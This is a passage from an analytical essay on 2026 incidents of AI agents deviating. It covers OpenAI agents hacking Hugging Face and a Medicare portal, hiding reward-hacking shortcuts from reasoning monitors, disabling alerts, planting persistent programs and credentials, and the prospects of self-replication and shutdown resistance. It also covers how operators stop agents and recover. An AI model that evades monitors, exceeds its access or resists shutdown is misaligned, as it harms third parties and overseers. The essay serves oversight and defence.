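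Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides newer evidence from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run penalised shortcuts that appeared in the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

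Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with those features. The shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, and someone who counted the hacking-related words would have thought it was improving a great deal.

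The result comes from one small run, but the penalty probably caused the decline, because the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before in a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would have remained useful, though less so than its falling number of alerts suggested.

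This matters for OpenAI's retrospective claim because the agents in July were unusually candid. A later model might behave just as badly and write less about it. OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, but does not say whether they will read the reasoning. If they do, they could gradually weaken the monitor that OpenAI has just extended.

Monitors can also lose this evidence for reasons other than training pressure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence. If more of the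 reasoning happens there, a monitor has less to read. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Google could measure unmentioned shortcuts because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. An operator can similarly select sessions at random, establish from the logs what the agent did, and check whether its reasoning mentioned each deviation. If the share of unmentioned deviations rises while alerts fall, monitoring the reasoning is catching a smaller share of deviations.

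## Stopping deviating agents and undoing what they left behind

An alert has no effect until someone acts on it. The operator can "shut an agent down" by ending its session, cutting its communication, revoking its credentials or withdrawing the underlying model, but each of these leaves something running.

### Four ways to stop an agent

| Act | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the session | One run of the agent | Programs it started, tasks it delegated, other sessions that follow its plan |
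| Cutting communication | Messages and connections over the routes the operator closes | The agent's work inside its sandbox, and any route the operator missed |
| Revoking credentials | Access with those passwords or keys | The session itself, and access through other accounts or copied keys |
| Withdrawing the model | Every session that uses the model | Ordinary programs, accounts and files the agents created, and agents that run on other models |

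According to OpenAI, on 11 July an agent attacking Hugging Face installed a control program on the company's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Ending the agent's session would not have removed that program. Two days earlier, agents had obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package store that were valid for a year. Services accept a token in place of a password, so an operator that changes every password but doesn't revoke the tokens may not lock the agents out.

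When agents share credentials, as many of OpenAI's did, revoking them also locks out the well-behaved agents. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida describes how he avoided this in his own health-tracking app by giving its agent a separate identity. If he disables that identity, the agent loses access to the health data at its next request, while the rest of the app keeps working.

To withdraw a model, the operator has to know everywhere it runs. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind the attack, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Four days later it found another saved version from the same family handling a little traffic, and shut that down too.

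Vendors add to the confusion by using "kill switch" for different acts. The kill switch from Okta, an identity-management company, prevents an agent from obtaining new tokens, and an administrator has to activate it by disabling three separate records by hand. The kill switch from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, blocks a flagged agent's access to the model. The agent can then no longer work out its next step, but its passwords remain valid for any program that already has them. Both products leave the decision to a person. A company that buys either one should check which of the four acts it performs.

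### How much agents do before they stop

A response has three delays. Detection lasts from the first deviation until an alert reaches someone, decision lasts until that person orders a stop, and effect lasts until the agents have actually stopped. If N agents each take r actions an hour and the delays are in hours, then

actions before the stop = N × r × (detection + decision + effect)

Suppose 50 agents each take 120 actions an hour. In a 30-minute decision window, they complete 50 × 120 × 0.5 = 3,000 actions. If detection also takes 30 minutes and the stop needs 10 minutes to take effect, they complete 7,000 in total. Most of these actions may be harmless, but if one in 1,000 is irreversible, the operator should expect seven irreversible actions. At the same rate, 10,000 agents would complete 600,000 actions in the decision window alone.

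While people decide what to do, the operator can slow or restrict the agents without stopping them completely. Limiting each agent to 12 actions an hour would reduce the 3,000 actions to 300. Blocking transfers and deletions but still allowing agents to read files could be better, because it would prevent most of the irreversible actions and let some legitimate work continue.

The last delay can be much longer, depending on how a service checks tokens. Velida's tokens expire after about an hour, but the gateway in front of his data rejects them as soon as he disables the agent. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry would accept it for the rest of the hour, long enough for the 50 agents to complete another 6,000 actions.

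In July, OpenAI's longest delay by far was in detection. The alert came on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents' first contact with the public internet following the restart. The first tests were stopped about five and a half hours after the alert. A faster decision that day could not have helped Hugging Face, but it could have protected some of the secrets that agents read from OpenAI's own systems that afternoon.

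### Who may decide to stop

On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue, in effect making that the default unless they found a reason to stop. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most serious alerts. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the people it pages can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

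The new rule helps most when staff are unsure, and it might not have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders might have paused the test because the alert was genuine, or dismissed the alert as false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things. To prevent such a dismissal, OpenAI could define a false alert as one where the agents had permission for what they did, so that explaining why they did it would not be enough to dismiss the alert.

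The research team also has an interest in finishing its test. It should be involved because it probably understands the agents best, but it shouldn't be able to overrule a pause.

OpenAI is also building software to terminate tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help on a night when nobody answers, but not in a case like 27 June, when people answered and misjudged the danger. Velida suggests a more direct trigger, which would disable the agent if its tool calls stayed above a threshold for five minutes. The 50 agents would then complete 500 actions instead of 3,000 before being stopped. But the threshold would miss an agent that causes serious harm slowly.

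OpenAI plans a protocol for decisions that people must make, setting out who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, inform affected parties and approve a restart. It makes sense to let one person order a pause, since a mistaken pause usually loses a few hours of work, but to require more than one person to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart can bring the whole problem back.

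### The cost of stopping legitimate work

Most alerts can be false even with a good detector, so an operator that pauses agents after every alert will mostly interrupt legitimate work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. If p is the chance that an alert is real, H the loss a pause would prevent and C the cost of pausing for nothing, the operator should pause when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

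Suppose a day without the payment agent costs the invoice company €500 in late fees and staff time. If a rogue payment agent could make the forty transfers described earlier, worth €196,000, the company should pause it whenever the chance that it has really deviated is above about 0.25%. If the agent could make at most one wrong payment of €5,000, the threshold rises to about 9%. The same alert can therefore justify a pause at one company but not at another.

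This calculation leaves out how people respond to frequent interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 93% of permission requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to them. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. The tool also has a setting that turns the requests off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations, and people who are tired of approving requests have an obvious reason to use it. Staff may similarly look for ways around a pause that keeps interrupting their work.

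A badly timed stop can also cause damage. If the payment agent stops after sending the money but before marking the invoice as paid, the next session may pay the supplier again. The company can prevent this by having the bank software refuse a second transfer for the same invoice number. Large teams of agents need such precautions anyway. Martin reports that in Anthropic's proof experiment, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

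Attackers can exploit stopping mechanisms too. If a single suspicious message can pause every agent, an outsider can halt the company's payments by sending one. Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which blocking spreads from agent to agent. An automatic stop should therefore begin with the agents connected to the alert and extend to others only if there is evidence that they are involved, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify stopping everything.

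### What outlasts the agent

Responders usually know which agent to stop, but to recover they have to find everything it changed and everything others did as a result. For example, ending the session of the payment agent that corrected the supplier register leaves in place its note about the password, the altered register and any payments based on that register. Later sessions may have copied the password tip into their own notes.

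Restoring a backup solves only part of this. If the company discovers on Friday that the agent began to deviate on Monday, it can restore Sunday's register and payments table, but this erases the week's genuine entries and doesn't recover the money the bank has already sent. Checking the week's entries one by one keeps the genuine ones, but takes much longer and requires a record of who made each change.

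A key left behind by earlier agents may be all that new agents need to gain access to a system. On 19 July, in a separate OpenAI test, agents running a different unreleased model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package store that anyone could read. With it they could issue themselves new administrator credentials. The earlier agents didn't have to be running, and deleting their accounts would not have been enough to prevent this, because the key could produce new credentials for as long as the store accepted it.

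In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in the package store) that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. These counts cover only what responders found, so there may have been more. OpenAI also began to rebuild the compromised group of machines and its database and storage. Rebuilding takes a lot of work, but it is safer than repair when nobody can be sure the list of changes is complete. OpenAI later removed the package store from that research environment.

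Some changes an agent leaves behind can take effect after it is gone. Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement, but the test system could have started it automatically the next time it set up a machine from that image.

Deleting everything suspicious immediately would also be a mistake, because it can destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the files that its agents had stored on an outside service before removing them from public view. Had the files been erased, the Hugging Face logins in them would have been lost, and OpenAI might have taken longer to discover whom its agents had attacked.

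### Five questions for a defence

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defence by five things: the route to harm it blocks, what it can observe, how it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what recovery is still possible if it fails. Applying this to OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July helps explain why the agents were attacking again within days.

| Part | What the operator should state | OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July |
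|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which route to harm the defence blocks | The known flaws in the package store, but not the agents' ability to leave one another notes |
| Observation | What the defender can see | Unauthorised accounts and software changes, although the leaders in charge did not know about the message board |
| Intervention | What the defender can change, and when | Access to the store, nine days after agents took control of it |
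| Trust boundary | What has to stay sound for the defence to work | The rebuilt store, in which agents found another flaw by 8 July |
| Recovery | What the operator can still repair, and how to verify the repair | A store without the old messages, but with the same research model and the same unsolvable tasks |

One of the survey's main findings is that containing a compromise is not enough to recover from it. Revoking a credential doesn't retrieve what an agent copied with it, and reducing an agent's influence over a team doesn't remove evidence it has already put into shared memory. Yang and colleagues say recovery requires finding everything that descends from the original compromise, revoking the authority it passed on, repairing the shared state and verifying that the system is secure again. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. They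 give no count for this comparison, but their audit of 44 evaluation works is consistent with it. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the works, which therefore offer little evidence about removing an agent from a running system. Of the 20 that used full traces, only one reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which, and responders need that information to trace what descends from a compromise.

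Practical guidance has a similar gap. OWASP's advice on rogue agents, which Velida quotes, recommends kill switches, revoking credentials and isolating suspicious agents for examination. It also covers recovery, but focuses more on restoring the agent itself than on the files, accounts and messages the agent left in other systems. For his own app, Velida adds a step to review the affected conversations and delete those with misleading health advice.

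Anthropic's experiment with 1,000 agents had a setup that should make recovery easier, although Martin presents it as a way to contain the team. Closing the single gateway would have cut the agents off from the model, the shared code store and the database at once. Anything meant to outlast a sandbox had to be saved in the code store or the database, so an investigator would have two places to search. A computer also checked every submitted proof, so Anthropic could verify the final result without trusting the agents. Most operators cannot check their agents' work so completely, because a program cannot prove, for example, that a supplier delivered an order of cardboard.

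### Telling the people affected

Recovery may depend partly on people outside the operator's organisation, who can act only if someone tells them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

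*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

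The news reached his office 92 days after the breach. OpenAI recorded the incident within 54 days of the breach, and the email followed at least 29 days after that. The Australian government accounted for the last nine days. The delay between the record and the email is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI already knew whose system its agent had entered.

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But the agency could not check this against its own logs until it heard about the breach, and in the meantime someone else could have used the same flaw.

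An operator has some reason to verify an incident before reporting it, because a search through billions of runs will produce many false leads and agencies would soon ignore a stream of unconfirmed warnings. This could justify a delay of several days, but hardly a month, since the operator can state in a first notice what is still uncertain. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the company's logins, so it could act quickly when it recognised the urgency. It was less open about the German wiki. Fortune reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, although unnamed employees had known for weeks.

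Operators can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who contacts outsiders and how. A tip-off inbox that staff check once a day is a poor way to report a break-in to a government. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have saved at least a day.

### Conditions for returning an agent to service

Under OWASP's guidance, as Velida quotes it, an agent should return only after there is a trusted baseline, fresh attestation, a check of the software it depends on and human approval. Attestation means evidence that the agent is running the approved model, instructions and tools and behaves as expected. Velida suggests test questions for this. For example, if someone asks his health assistant which medication to take, it should refer them to a doctor and call no tools.

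Such questions can detect a broken or altered agent, but OpenAI's agents would probably have passed similar ones in early July, because the questions would not have included an unsolvable task or messages from other agents. A useful test has to recreate the conditions in which the agent deviated, including the presence of other agents if they contributed.

The replay also has to be run enough times. Suppose an agent deviated in 10% of replays before the repair. If the repair had no effect, the agent would still have a 35% chance of getting through ten replays without deviating. The operator needs 29 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. Rarer deviations require many more replays, so the operator has to rely more on monitoring after the restart.

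Before the restart, the operator should also be able to explain what caused the deviation, or change the model, the task or the permissions enough that the same cause is unlikely to matter. The operator should replace every credential the agent could have copied, including any keys that can create new ones, and restore or check the shared state that the agent will read. If the operator skips this last step, even an agent with no fault of its own can read the old note about the password after the restart.

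The agent can then return with less authority than it had. Velida suggests starting with one group of tools and adding the rest as the agent shows that it behaves normally. The payment agent, for example, could prepare transfers for a month while a person releases them. OpenAI now approves its models' return one workload at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on their environment, network access and prompts. This time it also didn't automatically restart its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

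The person who approves an agent's return to service should not be someone whose project is waiting for it. They should also see that the agent can be stopped, for example by having someone disable it during an ordinary working day and measure the time until its last action.

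## When a temporary lapse becomes a lasting loss of control

For several days in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, but it could stop them once it found them. A loss of control becomes lasting when people know about the agents and cannot stop them, or can stop them only with consequences they are unwilling to accept. This has not happened in any known incident.

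### Three degrees of loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which is separate from how hard it is to repair. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database has done permanent damage, but if it then obeys an order to stop, its operator is back in control.

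The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

| Degree | Term used by Stix and colleagues | Under the international report's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correct the lapse at little cost | Deviation | Not a loss of control | The Replit agent deletes a database |
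| People can contain the loss, but at great cost | Bounded loss of control | A loss of control if the cost is extreme | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and people have to take hospitals and ports offline to remove it |
| People cannot reverse the loss | Strict loss of control | A loss of control | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues use "deviation" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, only for events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. They set the upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event. In 130 works they found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the harm. Eight of these involved bounded losses and four ended in extinction.

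Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their data cannot distinguish severe harm that ends quickly from minor harm that nobody can stop. An agent that settles on a few thousand household devices, does little harm and resists every attempt to delete it would be classed as a deviation because of its low cost, even though nobody has regained control of it.

The international report's definition handles this case better because it depends on whether people can regain control. Its 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether an event counted as loss of control if recovery was possible but very costly. The report's new wording includes such events. *AI Loss of Control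 Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

The word "anyone" also matters, because on 13 July OpenAI did not know about the agents and so was not controlling them, but Hugging Face could still lock them out. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that would include the Replit case, though Stix and colleagues doubt its drafters intended this.

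### Agents that keep running out of reach

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as his main example. He concludes that AI systems have already broken out of their restrictions and into other people's systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical. To escape fully, an agent would need a copy of its model's weights running on computers that the operator cannot reach.

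*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI's finding that models' measured ability to replicate themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, and such behaviour usually appeared only in situations that prompted it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes tests by Palisade Research in which models hacked vulnerable machines, copied their weights onto them and started working replicas.

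A large model needs expensive hardware, which limits where it can run undetected. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with small models on cheap consumer devices. The small models could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match the stronger ones by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) relays the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

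Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point, but also slow to grow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. If defenders removed half the copies every three days, the number would stop growing. Nobody has tested whether copies can outpace removal on real networks where people are looking for them.

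Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the quality of 19 studies on eight abilities and tendencies. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they examined had opposing results. Their review only covers models up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newer experiments.

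### Computers, money and AISI's network test

An agent outside its operator's reach would have to rent computers or break into someone else's. There is little evidence that agents can rent them. The international report, published in February 2026, found that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. Neither of the replication studies in Uuk and colleagues' review showed a model acquiring resources, avoiding detection and expanding its computing power without human help. An agent might not need an income if it could steal access, and OpenAI's agents did find working logins on the open internet. But using a stolen login for a few days is much easier than paying for computers for months.

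The evidence that models can break into networks is stronger. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in, in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. A model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

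Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. All twelve attempts succeeded, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but only for this network under these conditions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation, the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a lasting loss of control, staying hidden matters more than getting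 in, because defenders can disconnect a machine once they find the intruder.

### Agents that disable the means of stopping them

OpenAI's agents have switched off alerts and removed a monitor during ordinary work. The international report describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Disabling monitoring leaves the off switch working, but people won't use the switch if they don't know they need to.

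Most evidence that agents resist shutdown comes from staged crises. One study in Uuk and colleagues' review tested 16 models and found behaviour that looked like self-preservation. But in its scenarios, the model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so the models may have just been solving the problem they were given. In another study, the behaviour became much rarer when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values.

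No incident described so far shows an agent defeating a determined attempt to stop it. A good test would have responders try to shut down a group of agents that had good reason to continue, and would measure how often the shutdown failed and how long it took.

### Agents that nobody will switch off

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasises that people can also lose control without any AI system taking it from them. The international report uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people come to rely so heavily on AI that they can no longer oversee it effectively.

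Suppose the invoice company has closed its manual payment process, so a day without the payment agent now costs it €100,000 instead of €500. A rogue agent could still cost it €196,000. Under the earlier rule, the company should now pause the agent only once the chance of a real deviation reaches about 34%, up from 0.25%. Even if each decision to keep the agent running were sensible, the company would have lost most of its practical ability to stop it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it can be hard to say when it happened.

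According to the international report, 30% of US workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did by mid-2025. People can use AI without depending on it, but the report also cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

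These results support one of the scenarios in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), in which a supervisor stops checking a system because it has performed well so far. They don't show how many organisations could still manage without their agents. An operator could test whether it can by switching its agents off for a day and recording which work stops.

### From recent incidents to catastrophic risk

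The argument that recent incidents point towards a catastrophe has four steps:

1. Agents are becoming more capable, including at things their operators forbid.
2. People are giving agents more access and more important work.
3. The same failures of oversight keep recurring.
4. A future lapse may therefore involve agents that people cannot stop.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one. They consider it highly likely that society would eventually face such a threat, because nobody can rule out malfunctions.

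Past growth in agents' capability is well measured. AISI's two network tests were less than eight months apart. The international report found in February that agents could not yet work independently for long periods, and by autumn Anthropic's 1,000 agents had completed their proof without a researcher directing them. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Continued growth in capability is a forecast, but a fairly safe one for the next year or two.

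Growth in deployment has also been partly measured, but the figures mostly cover office workers using AI. The argument depends on agents having wide permissions in places such as power grids, banks or AI research. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put them there. This is plausible, but operators can also respond to incidents by withdrawing permissions, as OpenAI did with some of its tests.

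The incidents provide more direct evidence of recurring oversight failures than of other lasting losses of control. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents repeatedly built message boards, and that researchers found the agents had reached at least 12 more websites after the German wiki. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million.

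OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all made mistakes in setting up or supervising cybersecurity tests, so the problem extends beyond one careless organisation. But all three were testing for dangerous abilities, so their failures may not be typical of ordinary deployments. We can only forecast whether such failures will continue as organisations learn from them.

The last step, from a temporary lapse to a lasting loss of control, is the least certain. The incidents are mainly evidence that agents sometimes act against their operators' wishes. Showing that a lapse could become permanent would also require evidence that agents can survive on their own, resist removal or become indispensable, and the evidence for each is incomplete. The international report concludes that there is too little evidence to determine how today's abilities and tendencies would scale to a loss of control.

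Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. They add that no responsible researcher could run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Weak evidence is therefore partly to be expected whether or not the danger is real, and it should change a reader's opinion only a little in either direction.

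### How strong are the objections?

Every known case ended, which is evidence against the idea that agents are already beyond control, but that evidence has limits. If 100 similar incidents had all ended, the chance that the next one would not end could still be as high as 3%, and it might involve a more capable model. Some cases also ended because someone other than the operator acted. Hugging Face locked out the last attackers, and outsiders exposed the wiki. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might never detect the most severe incidents, which would then be missing from the record. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it is not evidence that such incidents have happened.

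Many of the most alarming results came from models with their safeguards off. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against misuse, but it is less reassuring about an agent that starts breaking into systems by itself, because there may be no forbidden request to refuse. The agents that interfered with OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing routine work, not taking a test of dangerous abilities.

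Experts quoted by Live Science worry more about criminals using agents than about agents acting alone, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. They may well be right about the near future. Agents that a criminal still directs would not count as a loss of control under the international report's definition, because someone controls them. But a criminal who releases agents that can copy themselves may be no more able to recall them than anyone else, so misuse could also lead to a lasting loss of control.

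A stronger objection is that agents need hardware, electricity and network connections, and people can take all of these away. A cloud company can close an account, and an owner can unplug a server. This makes a permanent escape by a very large model hard to imagine today, unless it has help or nobody notices. Small models could hide more easily, but they are less capable. The objection would weaken considerably if models became small enough to run almost anywhere and capable enough to avoid removal. It also does not apply to agents that people depend on, because shutting them down would hurt the people who did it.

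Defences are improving too. Besides extending its monitoring, OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. Sourbut notes that ordinary cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year but remains largely manageable, partly because defenders also find flaws and repair them. Nobody has measured whether defenders are gaining on agents overall, and AISI's test could not show this because its network had no active defenders.

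The claim that society will "eventually" face a lasting loss of control depends heavily on how the yearly risk changes. Suppose the risk is 1% this year. If it stays at 1%, the cumulative risk reaches about 63% over a century. If better defences halve the yearly risk every year, the cumulative risk levels off at about 2%. If growing capability and dependence double it every year, the cumulative risk passes 60% within seven years. The incidents of 2026 are too few and too varied to show which of these scenarios is closest to the truth.
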